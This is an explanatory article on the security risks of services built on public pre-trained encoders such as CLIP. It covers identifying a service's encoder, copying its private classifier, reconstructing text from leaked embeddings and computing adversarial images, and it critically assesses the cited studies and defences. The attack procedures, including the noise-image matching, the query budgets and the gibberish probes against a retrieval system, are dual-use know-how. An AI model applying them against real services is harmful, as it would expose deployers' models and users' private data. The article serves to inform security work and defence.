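# Deploying public pre-trained encoders: security risks, provenance checks, disclosure and responsibility

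## Public encoders and the services built on them

A pre-trained encoder is a machine-learning model that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, so a program that sorts photographs or finds documents can work on the embeddings instead of the raw pixels or words. Training a good encoder takes a very large general dataset and a lot of computing power. Many organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, publish their trained encoders online, and other companies build products on them.

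Suppose a company wants its diet app to recognise dishes in users' photographs, and has tens of thousands of labelled pictures of food. It downloads CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025). The training moved each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The company needs only the image encoder. It runs its food pictures through this encoder, stores the embeddings, and trains a small classifier to name the dish from its embedding.

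### The composition g(x) = h(f(x))

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, write such a service as a composition of two functions:

g(x) = h(f(x))

Here x is the photograph, f is the public encoder, h is the company's own model, and g is the downstream service the company offers to customers. OpenAI, which trained and released f, is the publisher, and the company is the deployer. A customer sends x and receives g(x), but the embedding f(x) never leaves the deployer's servers.

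To train h, the deployer takes its labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a function that grows as the answer gets further from the correct label. The search runs over θ alone. Since f stays constant, the deployer can compute each embedding once and never run the encoder again during training. An embedding from CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, has 768 numbers. A linear classifier for 101 dishes needs one weight per number and one constant for each dish, which comes to 101 × 769 = 77,669 parameters. The model that the company downloaded has about 0.4 billion.

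Fu and colleagues built the services for their experiments this way. They took six image encoders from Hugging Face, the main public hub for model files, and trained small classifiers on each for three unrelated tasks: recognizing everyday objects, house numbers and food. Each encoder could be used for any of these tasks without changing its weights.

The embedding is all the information h receives about the photograph, so if two images have the same embedding, g returns the same answer for both, however carefully the deployer trained h. The service's reliability therefore depends in large part on f, which the deployer did not make.

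Companies accept this because training their own encoder is so expensive. The maker of a diet app cannot afford to collect hundreds of millions of captioned images, or the computing power to train on them. Fu and colleagues describe a division of labour in which suppliers with enough computing resources do the general training and everyone else builds on top at relatively little cost. Companies save as much time as money, since a classifier of this size trains in minutes on stored embeddings. Running costs also matter. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of the hub, notes that models with hundreds of millions of parameters support search, tagging and document processing, and a company can run models of that size on its own modest hardware.

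### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

In linear probing, the deployer trains only a small classifier and leaves the encoder's weights fixed. Strictly, the classifier is a single linear layer, as in the calculation above. Fu and colleagues used a small multi-layer network, but they also kept their encoders fixed. Fixed weights matter to an outsider because they mean the service uses the same encoder f that is on the hub.

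Full fine-tuning trains all the encoder's weights further on the deployer's own data, together with h. The service becomes g(x) = h(f′(x)), where f′ starts out equal to f and changes during training. This takes more computation than linear probing because the embeddings change at every step, so the deployer cannot compute them once and reuse them, and because it updates hundreds of millions of weights rather than thousands. It is worthwhile when the deployer's inputs look unlike the general training data, as medical scans do. The deployer can keep f′ private, but its starting weights are public, and how closely f′ still resembles f depends on how long the deployer trained it and how large the updates were.

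Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is an intermediate arrangement that adds or adjusts a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the hub's download history, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) put models made with such methods at 8.8% of downloads in 2025. Another intermediate arrangement is to download an encoder that somebody else has already fine-tuned. In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, Bourdois (2025) found that general-purpose text encoders made up 22.3% of the 50 accounts' downloads and their fine-tuned descendants another 22.7%.

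### Encoders inside larger systems

A chatbot that answers questions about pictures has the same structure with a much bigger h. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage training recipe that keeps the vision encoder frozen throughout. The first stage trains only a projector, a network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in. The second trains the projector and the language model together. Yang and colleagues ran the recipe on 70 encoders with three language models each, for 210 combinations.

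LLaVA is a well-known example, and the version examined in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) joins CLIP ViT-L/14 to the language model Vicuna. Encoders trained in CLIP's manner are the most common choice in such systems, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), and many later systems use SigLIP, a Google variant with a training objective that takes less compute. *Scope* (2025) also reports that these encoders are popular, and adds that the developers of the Qwen-VL series started their vision encoder from CLIP weights. However, "CLIP-style" covers many different files, so these surveys are better evidence that systems share a training method than that they share the same file.

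Teams probably settle on the same few encoders partly because comparing them takes so much compute. Each candidate needs its own round of multimodal training before anyone knows how well it works with a given language model. Linear probing takes much less compute, but Yang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.48 to 0.59 between its scores and the finished systems' performance. A team that cannot carry out 210 training runs has good reason to use the encoder that others have already chosen.

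Document search needs even fewer private components. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes dual encoders, which encode two texts separately and then compute the similarity of their embeddings. To search its archive, a company encodes every document once and stores the embeddings. The system then encodes each question and returns the documents with the closest embeddings. Here h can be a fixed distance measure that needs no training, and the private part is the archive.

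### How much rests on a few encoders

The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's published analysis of its own traffic from January to August 2026. The hub held 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. One text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It has 22.7 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and is usually used to compare sentences. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022, and none dated from 2026.

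Other download counts are consistent with this. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a snapshot from 9 July 2026, in which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models. Hugging Face's own listing showed 260 million for the same encoder and 33 million for CLIP ViT-L/14. Compared with the seven-month total, these appear to be monthly figures.

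However, download counts are a poor measure of how many services use a model. A test server that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads without serving any users. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that an image classifier for detecting sexual content ranked first in downloads on the hub. Bourdois, using all-time totals a few weeks later, ranked it seventh and admitted that he did not know who was using it so heavily. In *State of Open Models in 2026*, theCUBE Research interprets the totals as a sign that companies have built small, older models into their production pipelines. This is plausible, but the analysts offer no deployment data to support it.

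Longpre and colleagues tried to exclude automatic downloads. They counted one download per user per day and, for their rankings, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. By that measure, BERT, a text encoder from Google, took 2.9% of all downloads between 2020 and 2025, and CLIP ViT-L/14 took 2.1%. Those are large shares for single models out of 851,000. But the one-year limit also excludes every download by a deployer that adopted CLIP in 2023 and has kept it since, which is the kind of use at issue here. Actual reliance on old encoders therefore lies somewhere between what the raw and filtered counts suggest.

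Encoders make up a falling share of downloads as people download more generative models. Among the heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues annotated by hand, text encoders fell from 76.8% of downloads before late 2022 to 32.8% in 2025. These 2,875 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face attributes that percentage to the "top 200" models, apparently because the sample took the top 200 of each week. Bourdois reports a higher figure, more than 45% for text encoders and their fine-tuned versions, but this does not conflict with the 32.8% because it uses all-time totals for the 50 most downloaded publishers. Download counts also miss encoders packaged inside other models. For example, downloading a vision-language model that includes its own copy of a CLIP encoder does not add to CLIP's count.

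### Who can see and change what

Five parties matter in the discussion below. Attackers are not a separate party because they usually start with the same access as a customer or a researcher.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The encoder's weights, training data and training method; not the list of services that run it | Future releases; not the copies already downloaded |
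| Hub | Every uploaded file and the requests for it | Whether a file stays available, and what warnings accompany it |
| Deployer | The encoder's weights, its own model h, its own data, customers' queries | The choice of encoder, h, the encoder's weights if it fine-tunes, the terms of access |
| Customer | Its own inputs and the service's answers | Its inputs |
| Researcher | The whole public encoder, and any service to which a customer has access | Nothing in the service directly; can report or publish a flaw |

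Deployers often know less about their encoder than the table implies. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Groups that compress or repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, so the file a deployer downloads may not come from the organisation that trained the model.

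Publishers have little control over how their encoders are used. The model card for OpenAI's *clip vit large patch14*, the description that accompanies the files, names AI researchers as the intended users and lists any deployed use, commercial or not, as "currently out of scope". How such a statement affects liability is a legal question. Companies still distribute software that uses CLIP. One maintains *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a copy of the weights for use with its own programs.

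### Four terms

An *adversarial input* is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In an image, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the alteration on one model and uses it to mislead another model that they cannot inspect.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Planting one requires tampering with the model or its training data, whereas adversarial inputs work even against honestly built models.

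*Provenance* is the history of a model file: who produced it, who has altered it since, and which earlier model it derives from. A provenance check tests some part of that history. For example, the software for the CLIP mirror just mentioned computes the downloaded file's SHA-256 value, a kind of fingerprint, and compares it with the expected value.

*Coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure, means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, and giving them time to act, before making it public. An ordinary program usually has one vendor to notify, but a shared encoder may have a publisher and many deployers whom nobody has listed.

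### The private model on the public encoder

The deployer of the diet app can protect h well by keeping the weights on its own servers, limiting how many queries each customer makes and watching the logs for odd traffic. These measures don't protect f, because an attacker can download CLIP, run it on a private machine as often as the budget allows and measure exactly how each change to a picture moves the embedding. The deployer sees no queries until the attacker has finished preparing and sends one to the app.

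This access has limits. The attacker does not know h, so cannot be sure where the service's decision boundaries lie. If the deployer has fully fine-tuned the encoder, the public file only approximates the one in use. Openness also helps defenders, since a deployer or an independent researcher can test the same weights and find a weakness before an attacker does. But the deployer has to look for weaknesses in a model it did not train, often without the training data, while an attacker needs only one that carries over from f to g.

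The attacker also has to know which encoder to study. Most deployers do not name theirs, but there may be few candidates. Fu and colleagues assume that real services mostly use encoders from a few reputable technology companies, and the download figures give this some support. How much withholding the name protects a service depends on whether an outsider can identify the encoder from the service's answers, which is called encoder inference.

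## What outsiders can learn from a service that uses a public encoder

A customer of the diet app sees only the names of dishes. Fu and colleagues showed that such answers can be enough to identify the encoder behind them. Their method, Pre-trained Encoder Inference (PEI), requires an ordinary customer account and a list of encoders the service might use. An attacker who knows the encoder can more easily copy the private model h and compute misleading inputs, which the next section covers. If stored embeddings leak, knowing the encoder also helps the attacker reconstruct the data behind them.

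### Images that match under one encoder only

PEI works because encoders discard much of the information in their input. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers and a CLIP embedding of 768, so many different pictures have nearly the same embedding. The encoder's weights determine which pictures have similar embeddings.

Suppose the attacker suspects that the app runs on CLIP. The attacker takes a photograph x, say of a dog, and a second image x′ that starts as random noise, and adjusts the noise in small steps to shrink

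‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

the squared distance between the two embeddings under CLIP. The result still looks like coloured noise to a person, and under a different encoder its embedding is nowhere near the dog's. The attacker then sends both images to the service. If the service runs on CLIP, h receives almost the same numbers twice and will usually give the same answer twice. If it runs on something else, the answers agree only by coincidence. It makes no difference that a diet app has no category for dogs, since only the agreement counts. The same images therefore work against a dish recogniser and a reader of house numbers.

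Fu and colleagues took ten photographs from a public collection and made five noise images for each, which gives 50 per candidate encoder. A candidate's score ζ is the share of its 50 noise images that get the same answer as their photograph. To decide whether one score stands out, the attacker converts each into a z-score:

zᵢ = (ζᵢ − mean of all the scores) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

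If exactly one candidate encoder has a z-score above 1.7, the attacker concludes that the service uses that encoder. Otherwise, the attacker concludes that the service's encoder is not among the candidates. Fu and colleagues chose 1.7 because a normally distributed score would exceed it only 4.45% of the time.

They tried this on 18 services of their own, built from six encoders and three tasks, and identified the encoder in 16. Both failures were on services that read house numbers. In one, the right encoder had the highest score but a z of only 1.54. In the other, built on the small network MobileNetV3, the right encoder scored lowest of all six. The method did not name a wrong encoder in either case. Varying h between one and four layers made little difference in the two services where they tried it.

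PEI also worked on LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. Because LLaVA-1.5 gives free text instead of a category, Fu and colleagues asked it to rate how similar each noise image was to its photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct encoder, the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images, averaged 0.73, and the next highest of the seven candidates averaged 0.66. The correct encoder's z-score of 1.88 was the only one above the threshold. The version of the same CLIP model for smaller images scored only 0.61, so PEI can distinguish closely related encoders.

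### What it costs, and what the deployer sees

The attacker does nearly all the work without querying the target. Fu and colleagues assumed that the attacker can only query the candidate encoders through a paid interface, and so must find by trial which pixel changes help. Their procedure takes 100 steps, each testing 100 random directions with two queries per direction. One noise image therefore takes 20,000 queries, and the 50 images needed for each candidate take 1 million. At $0.0001 per image, a typical price in May 2025, each candidate costs about $100.

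This is an overestimate for a public encoder. Someone who has downloaded the weights can calculate the best direction exactly at each step and pays only for computing time. Fu and colleagues also reused one set of images per encoder against all three kinds of service, so an attacker pays once per encoder rather than for each victim.

The target receives far less traffic. For six candidates, the attacker sends 310 queries: 6 × 50 noise images and the ten photographs. An app that allows each customer 50 pictures a day would process them within a week. The LLaVA test needed 700 questions, because each of its 7 × 50 comparisons was made in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. Limits on volume will therefore not stop the attack unless they are tight enough to turn away ordinary customers too.

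The queries stand out more for their content than their number, because 300 of the 310 are images of noise, not photos a diner would take. Fu and colleagues suggest screening for unusual inputs, but did not test it. They expect that attackers could disguise their images with techniques known from other attacks, which they did not test either.

### How much a high z-score proves

Many of the successful identifications have a z of exactly 2.04, which looks like strong and consistent evidence but is partly an artefact of the formula. Suppose that all N candidates but one have the same score and the remaining one is higher by d. The mean rises by d/N, so the top score lies d(N − 1)/N above it, and the standard deviation works out at d/√N. Dividing one by the other gives

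z = (N − 1)/√N.

The gap d cancels out, so with six candidates z is 5/√6 = 2.04 whether the leading candidate is ahead by 50 matching images or by one. This is the highest value that six scores can produce.

CLIP on the food task is a case of the latter. One of its 50 noise images got the same answer as its photograph, no other candidate had any matches, and z was 2.04. Microsoft's ResNet-50, an older type of image network, reached the same z on the food task with two matches. Hugging Face's ResNet-34 had 26 matches on the everyday-objects task, but its z was no higher. All three identifications are correct, but chance could have produced one or two matches much more easily than 26. The 4.45% error rate is not reliable here either, because it assumes a normal distribution, which z-scores from six candidates cannot follow. With only four candidates, z cannot exceed 1.5, which is too low for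 the test to identify anything.

The same arithmetic explains an error that Fu and colleagues report but leave out of their summary. Their introduction states that the attack "never makes false-positive predictions", even when the right encoder is missing from the list. They tested this on the six services for everyday objects, each time removing the right encoder from the list and repeating the test with the remaining five. In one of the six cases, the test picked a wrong encoder. Their published scores show that, for the service built on Hugging Face's ResNet-34, one noise image for ResNet-50 matched by coincidence and the other four candidates had no matches. With five candidates, that gives z = 4/√5 = 1.79, just above the threshold.

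An attacker could also require a minimum number of matches. A minimum of five would have prevented this error, but it would also have discarded three of the 16 correct identifications, all on the food task. Sending more noise images per candidate would be a better remedy, though it would take a few hundred more queries.

Identification was much more accurate when the right encoder was on the list. Fu and colleagues retrained h five times for each combination of encoder and task and found no wrong identifications among those 90 services. But a real attacker does not know whether the list is complete, so the relevant figure is one error in six, which comes from a very small sample.

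### Conditions nobody has tried

Every encoder in these experiments was frozen. If a deployer fine-tunes f into f′, noise images computed to match photographs under f may no longer match them. We don't know how much training it takes to break the match, and this is the most important open question for a deployer who fine-tunes lightly.

Fu and colleagues also did not attack a live commercial service. They built the 18 classifiers themselves, and LLaVA-1.5 is an open model. A commercial app may crop or compress pictures before encoding them, or reject pictures that contain no food, and any of these could spoil the comparison.

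They also tested JPEG compression as a defense. Saving each incoming picture as a JPEG before encoding it stopped the attack on both services where they tried it, but the attack worked again once they enlarged the noise images before sending them. They also propose building a service on several encoders at once, since PEI assumes a single one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and each extra encoder adds computation to every query.

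### Search systems reveal their encoder too

PEI depends on adjusting pixels gradually, which does not work for text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) presents a simpler approach for document search, based on the fact that different encoders place different documents closest to a question. If the documents are public, an attacker can build a private copy of the system with each candidate encoder, send the same question to the service and every copy, and rule out each candidate whose copy returns a different set of documents from the service.

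Raelijohn and colleagues tested whether an attacker can identify a system's encoder by seeing only which documents it returns, without their order or similarity values. They compared 13 open text encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded model on the hub, using about 7,400 passages and a question generated for each. When the system returned three documents per question, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions were each enough to tell all 13 encoders apart. With five documents, the number rose to 4,547. Meaningless strings of letters worked even better, as each of the 11 they tried was enough to tell all the encoders apart.

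They repeated the test on AnythingLLM, an open-source program that offers three encoders and uses a language model to answer questions from retrieved documents. The language model usually refused to respond to gibberish, but the program still displayed the retrieved passages, which were all the attacker needed.

Their attack has stricter conditions than PEI. The attacker must possess the documents, so a company that searches a private archive is not exposed to it. The right encoder must also be among the candidates, because the procedure stops when one candidate remains, even if that candidate is wrong.

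A deployer can refuse to return documents whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, none of the gibberish strings worked and only 194 of the generated questions did. However, an attacker needs only a few such questions and can search for them offline. The threshold can also make the search worse. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the share of relevant documents among the top 1,000 results fell from 97% to 82%. For e5-large-v2, the share did not fall even at 0.75, but that threshold filtered out almost nothing, as the system still returned 998.6 of 1,000 documents on average. Deployers can also hide the retrieved passages and show only the finished answer, but then users cannot check where the answer came from.

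### Copying the private model

The private model h may be the only part of the service that the deployer made. To copy it, an attacker sends many pictures to the service, records the answers and trains a model to reproduce them. Knowing the public encoder f makes this easier, because the attacker can compute f(x) for every picture x and then has to learn only the small function from f(x) to the answer.

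In the simplest case the attacker needs hardly any training. Suppose the diet app returns an exact probability for each dish and h is a single linear layer with weights w and constants b. Then for any two dishes A and B,

log(p_A / p_B) = (w_A − w_B) · f(x) + (b_A − b_B).

With a 768-number embedding, the right-hand side has 769 unknowns for each pair of dishes, and each photograph supplies one equation. In principle, 769 sufficiently varied photographs determine h completely. Rounding the probabilities or returning only the top dish prevents an exact solution, but an attacker can still train an approximate copy.

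Fu and colleagues measured how accurate approximate copies are. They sent 50,000 general photographs to each of three services built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50 with a three-layer h. They then trained one copy on the right encoder, one on a wrong encoder (CLIP), and one from scratch. The table gives each copy's accuracy when the service returned its raw scores for every category.

| Task | Original service | Copy, right encoder | Copy, wrong encoder | Copy from scratch |
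|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 91.88% | 91.48% | 77.35% | 19.41% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 67.22% | 55.80% | 8.60% | 14.54% |
| Food (Food-101) | 68.66% | 62.61% | 29.62% | 2.40% |

On everyday objects, the copy was almost as accurate as the original and gave the same answer on 98% of the test pictures. When the service returned only its top answer, the copy's accuracy was still 89.38% for everyday objects and 49.10% for food, but dropped to 26.61% for house numbers.

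The comparison with a model trained from scratch exaggerates what an attacker gains by identifying the encoder, since anyone can start from some public encoder. A fairer measure is the difference in results between using the right encoder and using a wrong one, which is 14 points for everyday objects, 33 for food and 47 for house numbers. Fu and colleagues tried only one wrong encoder, and an encoder more similar to the right one might have done better.

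Although CLIP was not the encoder the service used, a classifier built on it and trained on correctly labelled food pictures reached 94.66% accuracy, far above the service under attack. An attacker who has labelled food pictures therefore has no reason to copy this service. Copying is worthwhile where labels are expensive, as with medical diagnoses, and in those cases the deployer's labelled data is the asset at risk.

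Copying takes far more queries than identification (50,000 versus 310 in this experiment), so query limits are more useful against copying. But a study with an apparently opposite conclusion shows that copying can take far fewer than 50,000 queries.

### Why the Gecko study found little gain

In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a service in which each customer runs a public encoder on their own computer, encrypts the output and sends it to a server. The server applies its private model to the encrypted numbers without learning what they are. This protects sensitive images such as X-rays, and an answer takes about two seconds at most because only the small private model has to work on encrypted data. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether giving every customer the encoder makes the private model easier to copy.

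They sent up to 6,400 general photographs to a service that sorts pictures into 101 categories, with an accuracy of 95.48%, and trained three kinds of copy on the probabilities it returned. At 6,400 queries the results were:

- 85.71% for an attacker who started from the public encoder and retrained all of it;
- 83.38% for one who kept the encoder frozen and trained only what came after it;
- 55.81% for one who also reused the exact compression step that the service applies to the encoder's output.

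Wei and colleagues conclude that reusing the public parts gives no consistent advantage, but the 85.71% attacker they compare against already starts from the weights of the same pre-trained network. They therefore compared two ways of using a known encoder, whereas Fu and colleagues compared a known encoder with a wrong one.

Wei and colleagues also ran a test closer to that of Fu and colleagues, in which one attacker used the same encoder as the service and another used a different one. Again they found no consistent gain from using the same encoder, probably because of how their system, Gecko, is designed. An ordinary service passes the encoder's final embedding to h. Gecko takes outputs from about 50 layers of the network and compresses each into 2,000 numbers, for a total of 104,000 with the larger network they used. Its private model is a single linear layer, so the equation above applies,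 but with 104,001 unknowns per pair of categories instead of 769. An attacker with 6,400 answers has far too few to solve for them, which would explain why reusing every public part gave the worst copy. The ranking of the copies might well change with more queries.

Other results from the same study support this reading. When Wei and colleagues replaced the many-layered input with one of similar size that used only the network's final features, copies became 19 to 27 points more accurate. They also attacked a conventional service built by standard transfer learning on the same network. After 6,400 queries, the copy was 93.11% accurate, compared with 94.54% for the original. A deployer who uses a small classifier on a final embedding has a setup like that conventional service, so they cannot rely on Gecko's favourable result.

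Renting a private encoder instead of using a public one does not remove the problem. *BESA* (Ren, Liang et al., 2025) shows that outsiders can imitate a rented encoder using the embeddings it returns, even when the provider deliberately distorts those embeddings.

### Recovering text from stored embeddings

The attacks described so far use only the service's normal answers. Embedding inversion, which reconstructs an input from its embedding, requires the embedding itself. Companies that search documents keep millions of embeddings in a vector database, and copies end up in caches, backups and messages between servers. Some companies store the embeddings and delete the text, on the assumption that nobody can learn anything from a list of numbers. If such a database leaks, the harm depends on how much of the text an attacker can reconstruct.

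Early attacks recovered only a loose collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Morris and colleagues changed this in 2023 with vec2text, which uses two language models. The first turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker runs that guess through the same encoder to get a new embedding. The second model then uses the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them to write an improved version. The attacker repeats the encoding and rewriting until the new embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one. In its best setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

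In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to Google's public encoder GTR-base and to two encoders that their makers sell through an API. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind, and allowed up to five rounds of correction. The table shows the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base (public) | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed (Mistral) |
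|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General requests | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same requests, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but the texts and settings differ. Elaasar and Lopes do not present their rates as an upper limit, and more rounds or a wider search could raise them. The high figures for health come from prompts that people might type to a chatbot, many with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so they are weak evidence about medical records.

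The inexact reconstructions were often close in meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity from 0 to 100, every prose category averaged above 87 for all three encoders. But a language model that writes fluent requests could score quite well on this measure without much help from the embedding, and Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the embedding. They also did not check how often names, numbers or diagnoses survived, which people whose data has leaked would want to know. The exact matches are stronger evidence that the embedding reveals the text, since lucky guesses would not reproduce a particular 70-character sentence in a quarter of cases.

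The public encoder leaked least in this comparison. Vec2text doesn't need the encoder's weights, only the ability to run text through it, which OpenAI's paying customers also have. A public encoder is more convenient for an attacker because there is no bill and no provider who might notice. Training the two language models for GTR-base took 32 hours on five graphics processors, about half as long as for either commercial encoder. An attacker has to train them only once per encoder, and they then work on embeddings from any company that uses that encoder unchanged.

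### If the attacker does not know the encoder

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes inversion attacks as assuming that the attacker has both the embeddings and the model that made them. An attacker who has a stolen database but doesn't know its origin might therefore start by identifying the encoder. The length of the embeddings narrows the options, since GTR-base produces 768 numbers per embedding and OpenAI's encoder produces 1,536.

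Keeping the encoder's identity secret reduces what a thief can read from stolen embeddings, for as long as it stays secret. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, treats attacks that work without access to the encoder as evidence that the threat is universal, but the results so far are weaker than that. Raelijohn and colleagues list six inversion attacks, and every one needs either the ability to query the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. One of them, by Huang and colleagues (2024), needs only a small set of leaked pairs. Against OpenAI embeddings, it reached a word overlap of 0.22 with the original on one collection of texts, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is enough to recover a few words and perhaps the topic, but seldom a sentence.

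Attacks on known encoders are requiring fewer resources. Two of the six attacks, from 2025 and 2026, need no training. Instead, a general-purpose language model proposes texts, and the attacker tests them against the encoder.

Deployers can add random noise to embeddings before storing them, which blurs the search results along with the text. Another proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, this has no effect in practice, and it is easy to see why. Multiplying a list of numbers by a positive constant c changes its length but not its direction, and dividing by the length removes c again:

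cv / ‖cv‖ = v / ‖v‖.

For now, it is more dependable to give stored embeddings the same access controls and deletion dates as the text they came from, as Elaasar and Lopes recommend.

### Recovering images

With pictures, an attacker may not need inversion. Image encoders are designed to make content easy to extract, so anyone who has the encoder can train a classifier for any property on public photographs and apply it to the stolen embeddings. CLIP makes this even easier because its public text encoder produces embeddings that can be compared with those of images. Someone who stole the diet app's database could embed the phrase "a hospital bed" and find the users' photographs with the closest embeddings. This would reveal what kind of thing a photograph shows without recovering the picture, but that information can still be sensitive.

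Fine detail can be harder to recover from a system that uses a vision encoder. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to read five-character access codes from the internal data of systems that combine images and language. Some recent systems have no vision encoder and feed patches of the image almost directly into the language model. The researchers recovered 21 and 22 of 24 codes from two of these, Gemma4 and Fuyu, but none from Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which have an encoder. In a larger test, they recovered 42 and 46 of 48 codes from the systems without an encoder, and none from any of the three with one, including LLaVA-1.5. The attack could nearly always find where the code was on the page in all five systems, but it could not read the characters in the three with an encoder.

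The data in this experiment was a grid with a separate list of numbers for each part of the picture. For InternVL, this came to over a million numbers per image. An image database normally keeps a single embedding of perhaps 768 numbers, which leaves much less room for a legible code. That is somewhat reassuring for deployers who store embeddings of scanned documents, but Zhou and colleagues tried only one family of attacks. Even for that family, no success in 48 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

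## Altered inputs that carry over from a public encoder to a private service

Someone who knows which encoder a service uses can also try to make the service give wrong answers. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph, uses their own copy of the encoder to compute a slight alteration, and uploads the altered photograph. This is a transfer attack from the public encoder f to the service g(x) = h(f(x)), where h is the processing the service applies to the encoder's output.

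### How a small change moves an embedding

The attacker adds a change δ to the input x and limits its size, usually by requiring

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

No number in the input may then change by more than ε. Each pixel of a digital picture has three colour values between 0 and 255, so ε = 4/255 lets each value change by at most four steps, which people rarely notice.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. Suppose one number in the embedding is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For a certain photograph the sum is 0.6, and the diet app's private model outputs "soup" above 0 and "salad" below. The attacker sets ε to 0.01, about two and a half colour steps, then lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one by that amount. Each change lowers the sum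 by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the app outputs "salad". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

The attacker needed the weights of f but nothing from h. The answer would still have changed if the app's boundary had been at 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0. Real encoders are more complex than weighted sums, so the attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction each pixel moves the output for that picture.

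However, h ignores some changes to the embedding. A linear classifier that turns 768 numbers into scores for 101 dishes ignores at least 768 − 101 = 667 independent directions. If an attacker only pushes the embedding away from its starting point, much of the change may be in these directions and have no effect on the scores. The attacks below differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Attacks that work without knowing the task

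In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (International Conference on Computer Vision, 2023), Zhou, Hu and colleagues trained a network to produce one pattern of noise that moves the embedding of almost any photograph far from where it started. "Downstream-agnostic" means that the attacker does not know what task the service performs. With ε = 10/255, the researchers attacked small encoders trained by fourteen methods, on tasks such as recognising everyday objects and traffic signs. Averaged over the combinations of datasets, the success rate for each training method was between 61% and 88%. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded about 90% of the time.

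This attack produces wrong answers, but the attacker cannot choose which ones. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, added that choice. Their attacker picks a target image x_t, perhaps a photograph of a salad, and looks for a change that makes

‖f(x + δ) − f(x_t)‖

as small as possible. Encoder inference uses the same kind of matching, but starts from random noise and puts no limit on the change. If the two embeddings nearly coincide, h will usually give both pictures the same answer, whatever its categories are. The directions that h ignores no longer matter, because the attacker is matching the whole embedding.

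Lei and colleagues tested encoders from ten training methods, all using the small network ResNet18 and trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, between 61% and 100% of altered images received the target's answer, depending on which photographs the attacker and the service used. Rates for individual encoders varied more, and for one encoder the rate was only 21%. On a version of CLIP, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time for eight of nine dataset combinations and 68% of the time for the ninth.

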